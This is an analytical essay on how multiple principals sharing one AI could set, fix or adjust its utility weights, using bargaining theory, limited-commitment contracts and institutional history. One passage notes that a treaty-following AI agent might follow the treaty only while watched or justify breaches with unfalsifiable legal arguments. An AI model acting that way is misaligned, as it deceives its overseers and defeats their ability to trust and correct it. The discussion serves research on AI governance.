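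In numerical tests where the parties had unequal endowments and technologies, Anbarci and colleagues found that equal sacrifice was still better for both unless the differences were substantial. When the parties were very unequal or the stakes were low, sometimes no rule was best for both, but neither of the other two rules ever was. The paper leaves out the Nash solution because it is hard to compare analytically, though in simulations it behaved much like Kalai–Smorodinsky.

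These results favour choosing the rule early. Once the guns exist, changing the rule only moves land from one party to another, so the parties will disagree about it. Before then, they can all gain from a rule that makes guns less useful. Two companies that agree to "work out new weights when the time comes" give up that benefit, because each must prepare for whichever rule the other might insist on.

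In a paper subtitled *How Norms against Threats Can Have Real Effects*, Anbarci and colleagues suggest that diplomats' statements against threats may be useful if they help to maintain a norm of giving threats little weight in the final division. This may be true even when the diplomats' governments keep arming, which makes the statements look hypocritical.

### Parties that need each other

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) adds trade and the Nash solution to the model. Two countries each have one unit of a resource, spend part of it on guns and contest the rest. Each can make a different good, and consumers want both. The countries trade after a settlement, but war makes trade impossible.

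The gains from trade depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one country's good can replace the other's. A low σ means that the countries need each other. Working out the model for two values of σ gives these results for each country:

| | Spent on guns, σ = 3 | Payoff, σ = 3 | Spent on guns, σ = 2 | Payoff, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 31% | 0.97 | 0 | 2.00 |
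| Nash | 37% | 0.90 | 20% | 1.60 |
| Split-the-surplus | 41% | 0.83 | 33% or 0 | 1.33 or 2.00 |
| War | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |

If the countries had no guns, the payoff for σ = 3 would be 1.41, much more than they get under even the best rule.

When σ is 2 or less, equal sacrifice removes the incentive to arm. Each country's ideal division then leaves the other enough of the resource to be a useful trading partner (about 15 per cent of it when σ = 2). Guns don't affect that ideal, so they don't affect the settlement. Split-the-surplus can also lead to unarmed peace when σ is between 1.5 and 2, but it has a second equilibrium in which both sides arm. Under the Nash solution, both sides always arm to some extent.

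The closest parallel for a shared AI is two principals whose work is complementary, such as a hospital that supplies patient data and a company that turns it into diagnostic tools. Neither would want the whole AI to itself if the other then had to stop working. Two rival banks are more like countries with a high σ.

In this model, the parties never gain by choosing war over a settlement, but the model has only one period. Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that the result may not hold if the parties can't commit to future divisions. They would then have to negotiate a new settlement in each period, perhaps arming again each time, while a victory might remove the rival for good. This is a reason not to recompute the AI's weights often. If the AI recomputes them every year, the principals have a reason to arm before each renegotiation, and one of them may eventually prefer to remove the other.

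Marimon and Rendahl (2016) study a partnership in which limited enforcement lets one partner increase its future bargaining power by reducing what the partnership produces now. Investment is too low at first, but the arrangement converges to an efficient one as the partners renegotiate. A shared AI might be obsolete before its principals reach that point.

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) ran an experiment on bargaining under the threat of conflict, varying how evenly matched the players were. When the players made their own demands, conflict was more likely if one side was much stronger, and outcomes were most efficient when power was balanced. When they responded to a mediator's proposal, the balance of power did not affect the likelihood of conflict. This is mildly encouraging for an AI that computes the weights itself and proposes them. But the experiment tested the effects of unequal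 strength, not how much people would spend to become stronger.

### Nash's variable threats

So far, A has only improved its own alternative, but it could also make B's worse. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to such situations with a two-stage game. The players first commit to threats, which they must carry out if talks fail. They then bargain, with the result of carrying out both threats as the disagreement point.

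To see which threats help A, recall that at the Nash solution each principal's weight times its gain is the same:

w_A × (u_A − d_A) = w_B × (u_B − d_B)

If a threat raises w_A × d_A − w_B × d_B, the left side becomes smaller than the right, and the agreement has to move in A's favour to restore the balance. A therefore wants w_A × d_A − w_B × d_B to be as large as possible and B wants it as small as possible, so their interests are directly opposed at the threat stage, even though both want an agreement. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) describes this as the maximin and minimax property of the best threats, which optimal play also has in games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

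A threat can therefore work even if carrying it out would hurt the party that makes it. Suppose A and B each have an old system worth 0.3 to fall back on, so the disagreement point is (0.3, 0.3) and they split the machine evenly. B's old system relies on A's data. Cutting off the data would cost A 0.1 in lost fees and make B's system worthless. By committing to do so if talks fail, A moves the disagreement point to (0.2, 0). The Nash solution then gives A 0.759 and B 0.651.

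If B can make a matching threat against A, the disagreement point becomes (−0.1, −0.1) and the split is even again. Unlike the outside offers, these threats don't lower either principal's payoff as long as the principals agree. But if they fail to agree, each now ends up with −0.1 instead of 0.3.

This depends on each side believing the other would carry out its threat. Nash assumed the players could bind themselves. Abreu and Pearce's *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015) gives his solution a firmer basis and extends it to long relationships in which the parties can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game. Principals who share an AI for years are in a long relationship, so one can't dismiss variable threats as an artificial assumption.

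If the principals can pay each other, a simple formula determines how they split the total payoff. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) splits any two-player game into a team game, in which both players get the average of their payoffs, and a zero-sum game, in which each gets half the difference between their own payoff and the other's. The players choose the outcome with the highest total, and the zero-sum game determines who pays whom. In the paper's example, the best joint outcome is worth 600 to one player and 80 to the other. The first player can guarantee being 200 ahead in a conflict, so the first player pays the second 160, which divides the total of 680 into 440 and 240.

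In the post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor points out that this formula gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting the others. If someone finds a new action that they don't care about, but that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, they can demand $500 for not taking it.

More principals mean more possible threats, because any group can threaten the rest. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a formula for games in which many players can make threats and selectively share information. Ten principals can split into two opposing camps in 511 ways, and the formula takes all of them into account. A data supplier that could disable several other members' systems would be valuable to almost any camp, and would receive correspondingly more even if no one expected a conflict.

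### Rules that give threats less influence

Diffractor suggests basing the disagreement point on what each side would want to do if talks failed. Formally, the disagreement point should be a correlated equilibrium, which is a joint plan (possibly using a shared random signal) that no player would want to abandon alone. In the data example, A wouldn't choose to lose 0.1 just to hurt B, so the disagreement point stays at (0.3, 0.3) and A gains nothing from the threat.

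The proposal gives up the harmless-sounding principle that having more options should never make a player worse off. Diffractor defends giving it up with the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If one car was built without a steering wheel, the other driver has to swerve. If that car is then given a steering wheel, its driver can swerve too, and the other driver will start to demand it. It can make sense to give way to a driver who never had a choice but resist one who does.

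The idea has two practical problems. A game usually has many correlated equilibria, so the principals may first have to bargain over which one to use. It is also unclear how to extend the idea to more than two parties, because what a group can achieve depends on whether the others cooperate or fight among themselves. Diffractor presents the idea as a way forward on an open question rather than a solution.

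A commenter on the post adds that a rule based on what each side really wants rewards a side for changing what it wants. A could train its negotiating system to value cutting off B's data for its own sake, and the threat to do so would then count. The commenter also argues that a player who can choose its whole policy in advance may have good reason to commit to a harmful threat, so such threats are more credible than they look.

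This matters more if AI systems do the negotiating. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) starts from the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans can't. Before they bargain over, say, shares of computing power or the specification of a jointly trained successor, they can commit to a minimum demand, delegate to a successor built to be stubborn, or refuse to receive news of the other side's commitments. An AI might refuse this news to show that the other side can't influence it by committing early, but this is risky because the other side might do the same.

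In that model, the agents can predict each other wrongly. If one locks in a demand for 50 per cent and the other for 70, they fight. The figures for threats above leave out the possibility that someone has to carry one out, so they probably understate the harm if AI negotiators race to commit first.

*Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) treats what a group could get by leaving as a limit on the agreement, without subtracting it from anyone's payoff. Binmore treats an individual's exit option the same way, so A's outside offer of 0.5 has no effect. Under his approach, A would need an offer worth 0.843 to gain as much as an offer of 0.5 brings under the ordinary Nash calculation. Ray and Vohra also require a group's threat to respect what its subgroups could demand, so two principals can't threaten to leave on terms that one of them would reject.

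This removes the reward for weak alternatives but keeps it for strong ones. A principal already close to the limit will find it worth spending a bit more, and one far below it won't. That seems a reasonable trade, since under any rule the others have to take seriously an offer that A would really accept.

Ignoring a party's power also makes an agreement harder to enforce when that party can take more than its share. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, gives an example in which two people can make something worth $1, but either can steal it unfinished and sell it for $0.60. A penalty of $0.10 is enough to deter theft if they plan to split the dollar evenly, but it has to be $0.40 if one of them is to get only $0.20.

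The division that needs the least enforcement depends on how the penalties work. Tatur shows that it can be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money. It is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if every attempt to take too much is equally likely to be detected and anyone caught gets nothing. In the computing example, an even split needs a detection rate of at least 29 per cent to stop either principal from seizing the whole machine. An 80–20 split needs at least 55 per cent, because the principal with 20 per cent has less to lose.

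### What a principal of a shared AI can do

The simplest way to prepare is to have a rival system ready. A company can keep a contract with another provider, and a state can build its own model or train enough staff to run one. Some of this spending is useful in itself, for example as a backup during an outage. The rest serves only as a threat, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much goes to each.

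A principal that controls something the others need can threaten to withdraw it. This could be a dataset, the building that houses the hardware, or the credentials for updating the system. Such a principal gains from making the others more dependent on it, perhaps by persuading them to shut down their old systems before the next review. The others have a reason to keep those systems running, even if that costs money, or to keep their best data out of the shared system.

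Third, a principal can remove options that nobody was going to choose. Suppose A runs the scheduling software and sets a quota that limits B to 64 per cent of the machine. B was using only 50 per cent, so its use doesn't change, but its best possible utility falls from 1 to 0.8. The Nash and egalitarian solutions do not change. Kalai–Smorodinsky raises A's share to 61 per cent, and equal sacrifice raises it to 64. Equal sacrifice is the rule most sensitive to quotas because it measures each principal's sacrifice from its best possible result, even though it is the least sensitive to threats.

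Principals can also misreport their utilities. The table compares the effects on A's share, assuming that B is honest and does nothing.

| What A does | Fixed equal weights | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Equal sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets an outside offer of 0.5 | 50% | 71% | 68% | 83% | 59% |
| Limits B to 64% of the machine | 50% | 50% | 61% | 50% | 64% |
| Says computing is twice as useful to it | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 64% |
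| Says computing is half as useful to it | 20% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 36% |
| Says its utility rises in a straight line | 75% | 67% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

Every column has at least one entry above 60 per cent, so the choice of rule determines which manipulation benefits A. Under the egalitarian solution, A wants to look as if it needs a lot of computing to make any progress, whereas under fixed weights or equal sacrifice it wants to look highly productive.

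In the last row, A lies about the shape of A's utility function but still values the whole machine at 1. A claims that the last units of computing are as valuable as the first, so the AI overestimates how much A loses by giving them up. Every rule in the table is vulnerable to this lie, including those that ignore the units of utility. Under the Nash solution, A can get at most two thirds of the machine with this type of lie, provided the AI accepts only utility functions without increasing returns.

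### Fixed weights and the intense user

Fixed weights work as their supporters intend in the first two rows. An outside offer that A wouldn't accept doesn't affect the AI, and neither does a quota that doesn't bind, so A has no reason to seek either.

They do badly in the third row. If A falsely claims that computing has become twice as useful, it gets 80 per cent of the machine, just as it would after a real doubling, and loses nothing by lying. If B exaggerates by the same factor, the split is even again, but both can keep raising their claims with no natural stopping point. Outside offers are less open to this abuse because the offer has to exist.

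The AI might infer principals' needs from how they use the system rather than from what they say, but principals can still exaggerate by marking every job as urgent or running jobs they don't need. Limiting each principal's urgent requests per month would help, since a principal who exaggerated on Monday would have fewer left for Friday. But it would also penalise a principal who really had many emergencies that month.

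Real changes in usefulness also cause a problem. Suppose either principal can make computing twice as useful to itself by developing a new application. Under fixed equal weights, A gains 1.08 if only A does this, but B loses 0.26, so the total rises by only 0.82. If the application costs 0.95, A will develop it even though the cost exceeds the total gain. B will then do the same, because it gains 0.97 by catching up. They end up with an even split and a utility of 0.46 each after costs, compared with 0.71 if neither had developed the application.

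Fixed weights can therefore also produce an arms race, over applications rather than outside offers. Under re-derived Nash weights, a principal that doubles its usefulness gains 0.71 and takes nothing from the other, so neither would give up 0.95 to do so. Under the egalitarian solution, a principal that develops an application gains only 0.19, because most of the machine then goes to the other principal, so many worthwhile applications would never be developed.

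Still, a race to find better uses for computing seems less harmful than a race to build threats, because principals who put too much into applications at least have the applications afterwards. One remedy is to write each principal's utility function into the agreement and have the AI ignore later changes. This stops both the exaggeration and the race, but it also removes one of the main arguments for fixed weights, which was that the AI can move computing to where it has become more useful.

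### The contest before deployment

If the principals derive fixed weights from a Nash bargain at deployment, an outside offer affects those weights just as it would at a later review, and the effect lasts longer because the weights are not renegotiated.

Suppose the arrangement lasts ten years and A gets an offer worth 0.5 a year. If A holds the offer when the principals fix the weights, it gains 0.136 a year, or 1.36 in total. If the principals re-derive the weights every year, A gains the same total only if it still has an offer at each review.

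Fixing the weights saves principals the cost of maintaining their threats, but not the cost of building them. If keeping an offer open costs 0.1 a year, both principals will pay it before every annual review, and each loses 1.0 over the ten years. If they fix the weights at the start, each pays 0.1 once and can let the offer lapse after signing. But if the threat is a rival system that costs 1.2 to build and nothing to maintain, it is worth building under either arrangement.

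Fixing the weights for ten years also makes a single negotiation matter more. A principal that is weak when the weights are set, perhaps because its own project has just failed, will have a low share for the whole period. It may therefore delay signing until its position improves, while the stronger side presses for a quick agreement. Principals may also try to influence who counts as a principal. Suppose A and B share a machine with equal weights, and A enters as two subsidiaries. If all three users have square-root utilities, each gets a third of the machine, so A's total share rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

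The principals can limit the contest by signing before anyone has had time to prepare, or by using a disagreement point from an earlier date. For example, they could agree to use the alternatives each had a year before the talks began, so that spending on threats after that date would gain nothing. A pre-agreed adjustment rule could keep the same baseline and still change the weights for other reasons. The principals would need reliable records of what each one's alternatives were worth at the time. The old baseline would also understate the position of a principal whose alternatives have really improved since then, and that principal may be able to leave.

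## Will principals keep to fixed weights when leaving pays?

A principal can still leave even if the AI can't change the weights. Under equal weights, A and B each get a utility of 0.707, so A stays if its outside option is worth less than that, such as 0.5. No court or penalty is needed to keep it. If the option rises to 0.8, A leaves. The machine then stands idle, and B's utility falls to zero because it has no alternative.

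B would rather give way than lose A. To keep A, the AI must give A 64 per cent of the machine, which leaves B 36 per cent, worth 0.6. A full Nash bargain with (0.8, 0) as the disagreement point would give A 87 per cent.

| Response to A's offer of 0.8 | A's share | A's utility | B's utility | A's weight ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep equal weights (A leaves) | none | 0.800 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Smallest adjustment that keeps A | 64% | 0.800 | 0.600 | 1.33 |
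| Nash bargain | 87% | 0.935 | 0.355 | 2.63 |
| Egalitarian bargain | 97% | 0.983 | 0.183 | 5.37 |

The smallest adjustment leaves A exactly as well off as it would be elsewhere, so B gets the whole benefit of A's staying. The Nash bargain gives A 0.135 more than it needs to stay and leaves B 0.245 worse off than the smallest adjustment does.

In practice the AI should probably give A slightly more than the minimum needed to keep A from leaving. If it estimates A's outside offer at 0.78 when it is worth 0.8, A leaves and B loses everything. If the AI aims for 0.82, B gives up less than 0.03.

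Sometimes no weights can keep both principals. The AI can match offers of a to A and b to B only if a² + b² is at most 1. Matching offers of 0.8 and 0.6 takes all of the machine's capacity. If the offers are 0.8 and 0.7, the AI can't match both, so the principals are better off apart and should not be held together.

### Sharing without a court

Economists have studied agreements of this kind among people who help each other through bad years when nobody can enforce their promises. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota 1993) models two people whose incomes vary from year to year. The one who is doing well can give something to the other. If either refuses to give what was agreed, both live on their own incomes from then on. An agreement is sustainable if neither person would ever do better by refusing.

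One of Kocherlakota's examples uses the same square-root utility as the computing example. Suppose a fair coin decides each year whether A or B has a working machine, and each principal values next year half as much as this year. If they always share evenly, each gets 0.707 a year, which is worth 1.414 in total. But the principal with the machine could leave and keep all of it, getting 1 this year and an average of 0.5 a year after that, which adds 0.5 after discounting. The total of 1.5 is more than 1.414, so that principal would leave. No other constant division would keep both principals from leaving.

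The best agreement that holds without outside enforcement gives 64 per cent to whoever has the machine. That principal gets 0.8 this year and can expect an average of 0.7 in later years. The total is 1.5, exactly what it could get by leaving.

The principals lose little here, because their average utility of 0.7 a year is only 1 per cent below the 0.707 they would get from an even split. They lose more if they care less about the future. If next year counted only a fifth as much as this year, the principal with the machine would have to keep 95 per cent of it, and average utility would fall to 0.60. If next year counted at least 59 per cent as much, the principals would keep to the even split on their own.

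Kocherlakota proves that if any fully efficient agreement is sustainable, then every agreement that is efficient among the sustainable ones eventually becomes fully efficient. In that case, a shared AI's weights may have to move several times but will then settle. The published version, *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996), ties the result to patience, since some of the risk always remains unshared if people are impatient enough.

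The number of principals who can leave also matters. If B can commit to staying and only A can leave, constant weights that give A a large enough share will always keep A from leaving. Fixed weights are harder to sustain when both can leave, because they must satisfy A in some years and B in others.

### Moving the weights as little as possible

*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) gives a rule for the general case. In each set of circumstances, there is a range of weight ratios that neither party would walk away from. If the ratio from the previous period is within that range, the parties keep it. If it is outside, they move it to the nearest end of the range.

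In the coin example, the ratio of A's weight to B's must be at least 4/3 when A has the machine and at most 3/4 when B has it. These ranges don't overlap, so the ratio must change whenever the machine passes from one principal to the other. If the principals were patient enough, the ranges would widen until they overlapped, and the ratio could stay permanently at a value in the overlap.

The rule is efficient for the same reason that fixed weights are efficient when principals can commit. A constant ratio uses all the gains from trading between periods, and each change in the ratio gives up some of them. The AI must accept that loss when A would otherwise leave, but a larger change than necessary would lose more. No other self-enforcing agreement makes one principal better off without making the other worse off.

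The ratio doesn't return to its old value once an offer has lapsed, because B would be worse off if it did. Suppose A gets an offer worth 0.9 this year and 0.707 next year, which it must accept now or lose. The AI could match the offer year by year, giving A 81 per cent of the machine this year and half the next. A's total would be 1.607 and B's 1.143. If the AI instead gave A about 65 per cent in both years, A's total would be the same, but B's would rise to 1.190 because B avoids one very bad year.

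In the second year, B will be tempted to ask to go back to half the machine, since A no longer has the offer. But A stayed because of the promise, and B still does better with 35 per cent than with nothing.

Ligon and colleagues tested the rule on data from three Indian villages, where households help each other with gifts and informal loans. In all three, the rule's predictions matched actual consumption more closely than those of full insurance or of a simpler model in which past transfers don't matter. It explained how a household's consumption responded to changes in income, but not how consumption differed between households, since richer ones consumed less than it predicted. Neighbours in a village know a good deal about each other's harvests, but two states that share an AI may know much less about each other's alternatives, so the rule could work less well for them.

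To follow the rule, the AI needs to remember only the current weights. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) shows how to solve a wide class of such problems by carrying past commitments forward as weights in the objective. The 2009 version applies the method to partners who invest together and may default. Whenever a partner would otherwise leave, its weight rises by the value of relaxing the constraint that it must be willing to stay, and the increase carries over to later periods.

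A planner who stops partway and optimises again arrives at the original plan with the updated weights, but not with the starting weights. The rule is therefore a pre-agreed adjustment rule, although it responds to outside options as supporters of re-derivation want. The principals can adopt it at deployment, and the AI never has to contradict an earlier plan.

### The remaining reward for outside offers

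Matching offers only when a principal would leave removes much of the reward for building threats, but not all of it.

| A's outside offer | A's utility, smallest adjustment | A's utility, Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.843 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.935 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.967 |

If A must give up 0.15 to arrange an offer of 0.8, it will do so before a Nash bargain, where the offer gains it 0.228, but not under the smallest adjustment, where the offer gains it 0.093. If A already has an offer of 0.8, improving it to 0.9 gains A 0.1 under the smallest adjustment and 0.032 under the Nash bargain. Compared with the Nash bargain, the smallest adjustment therefore gives weak principals less reason to look for alternatives and strong ones more reason to improve theirs.

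A keeps the higher weight after the offer lapses, so a single good offer can also benefit A for years. In the partnership model in *Recursive Bargaining with Endogenous Threats* (Marimon and Rendahl, 2009), this is why one partner at first spends too much on attracting outside offers for the other to match.

The spending stops after a finite time because offers have an upper limit. Once the partner's share is worth at least as much as the best offer it could attract, it has nothing to gain from searching. In the computing example, if nobody will offer A more than 0.8, A stops searching when it has 64 per cent of the machine. B is left with a permanently smaller share. The result assumes that only one partner can attract offers. If both can, they might keep overtaking each other.

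With more than two principals, the AI has to consider whether groups would leave, as well as individuals. Suppose three principals share the machine equally, with a utility of 0.577 each. Alone, each could rent 0.3 of a machine elsewhere, worth 0.548, so nobody leaves. But if two of them could rent 0.8 of a machine together, they would get 0.632 each, so any pair would leave. Bold points out in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* that most of this literature assumes the whole group can coordinate but a subgroup that leaves cannot. When subgroups can coordinate too, what a principal must receive to stay depends on the current position of the others who are tempted to leave.

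### If the principals bargain every period

These agreements rely on the threat that cooperation will end if someone breaks the terms. But after a breach, A and B could negotiate a return to cooperation. Ligon and colleagues suggest that the parties instead punish a breach by switching to whichever efficient agreement is worst for the one who broke the terms. This gives the other party the best result it could get, so it won't agree to reopen the deal.

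Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, think a model should also include what the parties do when they fail to agree. In their model, two parties bargain at the start of every period, can pay each other money, and divide any gain from agreeing in proportion to their bargaining power. If talks fail, they behave badly towards each other for a while, as in a strike, and then bargain again. A contractual equilibrium is a plan in which the parties always reach such a bargain and neither wants to deviate afterwards.

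*An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2023) illustrates this with an employer and a worker. An effort of e costs the worker e² and brings the employer e + e², so the joint gain is e. No court can enforce payment for effort, so the worker relies on the employer to reward it later.

Suppose both outside options are worth 0 and the next period counts half as much as this one. Under the usual approach, effort can be as high as 1, because the employer can promise the worker all of the future gain. In a contractual equilibrium, the employer bargains again before paying and concedes only the share that matches the worker's bargaining power. If the two have equal power, the highest possible effort is 0.5, and the joint gain is half as large. If the employer has all the power, the worker makes no effort.

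So even parties who always reach the best agreement still open to them can end up with a poor result. Miller and Watson find that the joint payoff may be lower than the best feasible one, no matter how patient the parties are.

Suppose A and B share an AI, and B spends months cleaning a dataset because A has promised B a higher weight next year. If the principals review the weights annually, A can bargain down B's reward once the work is done, and B will do less work if it expects this. A rule that changes the weights only when a principal would otherwise leave protects B better, since A can't reopen the terms just because a year has passed.

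### Binding the AI and binding the principals

The principals could also try to enforce the fixed weights with an external penalty for leaving. In the coin example, a penalty of 0.086 in utility would be enough to make the even split hold. Ligon and colleagues prove more generally that full insurance is sustainable if the penalties are large enough. Either a deposit that a principal loses by leaving or a long notice period would work.

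Locking the AI's weights doesn't replace such a penalty, and can do harm on its own. If A has an offer of 0.8 and nobody can change the weights, the AI can't give A 64 per cent of the machine, so A leaves and B gets nothing. A lock makes sense if a principal would lose a lot by leaving, or if the locked rule already includes the smallest adjustment that would keep a principal from leaving.

Keeping the weights fixed also depends on who controls retraining, because whoever can retrain the AI can change how much weight it gives each principal. At present, that is usually the developer. Anthropic trains its models to follow a constitution that it writes and revises itself, and OpenAI writes and revises a similar document, the Model Spec. Principals who rent such a model therefore have fixed weights only as long as the developer doesn't change them. They could make the developer a party to the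 agreement, or run their own copy and divide control of retraining so that no one can change the system alone.

Requiring unanimous consent for amendments suits this problem because B has a reason to accept new weights only when A would otherwise leave. If A's offer is worth 0.5, B refuses to change the weights and A stays anyway. If the offer is worth 0.8, B has a reason to agree, because it loses everything if A leaves. But the veto doesn't determine how far the weights move. B would accept anything better than nothing, so A may hold out for 87 per cent or more. The principals can prevent this if their agreement limits any change to the smallest one that would keep A from leaving and includes a way to verify offers. With three or more principals, majority voting would be riskier than unanimity, because a majority could rewrite the weights at the expense of the rest.

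Shutdown is harder to arrange. A principal that can switch off the AI can force a breakdown of the agreement whenever it likes, so it can use a safety measure as a bargaining tool. But a system that no single principal can stop is dangerous if it malfunctions. One solution is to let any principal halt the AI but require the AI to restart with the same weights. A halt would then interrupt the work without reopening negotiation over the weights, although a principal that can tolerate an interruption better than the others would still have some leverage.

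The agreement must also cover successor models. If it applies only to the current model, the principals will have to bargain again as soon as a better one appears. They need to carry over the record of the agreement, including the utility functions, the current weights and any adjustments.

### Machine-checked contracts and treaties

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a technical way to make AI systems keep agreements. Before an AI agent can run an operation, it must supply a computer-checkable proof that the operation respects the agreed constraints. The proof covers every case that the contract's model allows. A constraint such as "no change to the weights without both signatures" seems well suited to this method. It would be much harder to prove that the AI is maximising the right weighted sum, because that depends on what the principals value. A proof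 about the software also would not stop A from moving its work to another provider.

Principals may also send their own AI agents to negotiate. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) argues that promises between such agents are not binding, because people can start and end agents at will and the agents may have no lasting reputation to protect. It proposes written contracts that every agent can inspect and sign, so that an outside authority knows what they agreed to and can intervene.

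States often have no such authority above them. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, suggest that each state deploy AI agents that follow its instructions except where these would breach a designated treaty. One proposed use is to secure a promise by the leading states to share the future benefits of AI. A lagging state may doubt such a promise, because the leader's outside option improves as its advantage grows, making it easier to walk away. Maas and Olasunkanmi think treaty-following agents could make the promise nearly irrevocable.

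They also expect these treaties to be longer and more detailed than today's, with clauses that take effect only under specified future conditions. The smallest-adjustment rule could be one of those clauses.

The proposal faces serious obstacles, several of which Maas and Olasunkanmi raise themselves. They consider current agents too unreliable for it. A capable agent might follow the treaty only while someone is watching, or justify a breach with legal arguments that people can't fault. The agents would check their plans against the treaty through a chain of written reasoning, and *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the assumption that an AI can reflect on legal questions in this way and then refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi also leave open when a state may withdraw from the treaty or amend it, which is the central question for fixed weights. Unless the treaty covers replacements,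 a state could switch to an agent that doesn't follow it.

A partial solution could still be valuable. *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier piece on a related idea, notes that states and companies act only through agents. If one party can't show that its AI agents will keep an agreement, the other has little reason to sign.

### When the weights were wrong from the start

The more firmly principals are bound to fixed weights, the more damage a mistake can do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the ability to make credible commitments as "dual-use" because it helps parties cooperate, but it can also prevent recourse when the stakes are high, and it makes extortion easier.

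Suppose A and B agree on an even split, but someone enters A's utilities in the wrong units, so that every number is three times too large. With equal weights, the AI gives A 90 per cent of the machine, and B's utility is 0.316 instead of 0.707. If amendments need unanimous consent, A can block the correction.

The smallest-adjustment rule doesn't help B either, unless B has an offer worth more than 0.316. If nobody leaves an agreement, it may be a good one, or one of the principals may have nowhere to go. The rule corrects mistakes only for principals who have alternatives, which seems to be the most serious weakness of self-enforcing agreements.

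If the agreement states the intended division as well as the weights, an arbitrator can see that 90 per cent is an error and correct it without A's consent. The principals could also keep the settings easy to change for the first few months, when such errors are most likely to be discovered.

An arbitrator can't use the record if the intended division was a mistake, for example because both principals badly misjudged what the AI would be able to do. An expiry date would limit the harm. B loses 0.391 a year, which comes to 3.9 over ten years but only 0.8 if the weights expire after two. But the principals would have to bargain more often, with more spending on threats before each round. Two years may be reasonable for a new kind of system whose effects nobody can predict, and too short for one the principals understand well.

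The AI may be the first to notice that the weights no longer do what the principals intended. If it could correct the weights on its own judgement, the principals could not rely on them to stay fixed. But it can report the problem to all the principals at once, so that no one can secretly exploit it.

### Admitting new principals

A third principal, C, may want to join later. If C brings nothing and gets an equal weight, each principal has a third of the machine, and A's and B's utilities each fall from 0.707 to 0.577. A and B will either refuse to admit C or become more likely to leave. For example, A would now leave for an outside offer worth 0.6, which it would have rejected before.

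If C brings computing of its own, the principals can choose a weight for C that leaves A and B no worse off. Suppose C adds a quarter of a machine. An equal weight would still hurt A and B, because each would get a third of 1.25 machines, worth only 0.645, instead of half a machine. But if C's weight is 0.707 times A's, the AI divides the total 40–40–20. A and B keep half a machine each, and C gets back the quarter it brought. If pooling also lets the system do the work of 1.5 machines, all three gain.

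The ratio between A's and B's weights stays the same when C joins. Fixed weights are convenient here because the founders need to agree on only one new number. They do need to make sure that C isn't a subsidiary one of them set up to get a larger share.

Treaties often include accession clauses that let other states join later, and Maas and Olasunkanmi expect treaties for AI agents to include them too. A shared AI could have a similar clause, with a formula that sets a newcomer's weight based on what it contributes. This formula would give little weight to parties that contribute little, even if the AI's actions strongly affect them, such as a small state next to two large ones that run a system together. The founders are more likely to agree to guarantee such parties a place before deployment, when they don't yet know who will apply, than afterwards, when each new member visibly reduces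 their own share.

Newcomers also make later changes harder if each gets a veto. The principals can limit this by requiring C's consent only for changes that affect C's share. If A then gets an offer that B wants to match, the two can shift computing from B to A without asking C.

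## What happened in institutions that fixed or recalculated their members' weights

States have tried most ways of setting members' influence in the organisations they share. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have had vetoes since 1945. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, review their shares at least every five years. Governments in the Council of the European Union replaced negotiated voting weights with a population formula. Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite communications network, recalculated its members' shares every year.

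These are only four cases, and votes are a poor stand-in for weights on utility. In the computing example, the principal with the smaller weight still gets part of the machine, while a shareholder with 40 per cent of the votes can lose every ballot. When the European Economic Community began in 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Decisions on the Commission's proposals needed 12 of the 17 votes. Because the other five countries all had even numbers of votes, their votes in favour could never total exactly 11, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

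States can also bargain outside an institution, with aid, trade or threats, so their influence may change even if their formal votes don't. The four cases are therefore better evidence of how members change a rule, or fail to, than of which rule serves them best.

### The Security Council's fixed vetoes

The UN Charter gave the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council, which also had six elected members. According to Just Security, two thirds of the General Assembly must approve any amendment to the Charter, and two thirds of UN members must ratify it, including all five permanent members.

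Members have enlarged the Council once. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, the Assembly voted on 17 December 1963 to raise the membership from 11 to 15, and the change came into force on 31 August 1965. China, whose seat Taiwan then held, was the only permanent member to vote in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained. All five later ratified the change, probably because the new seats were all elected and the vetoes did not change.

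The enlargement has not kept up with the growth in UN membership. In 1945, 46 countries without permanent seats shared six elected seats, or about eight countries per seat. Today 188 countries share ten, or about 19 per seat.

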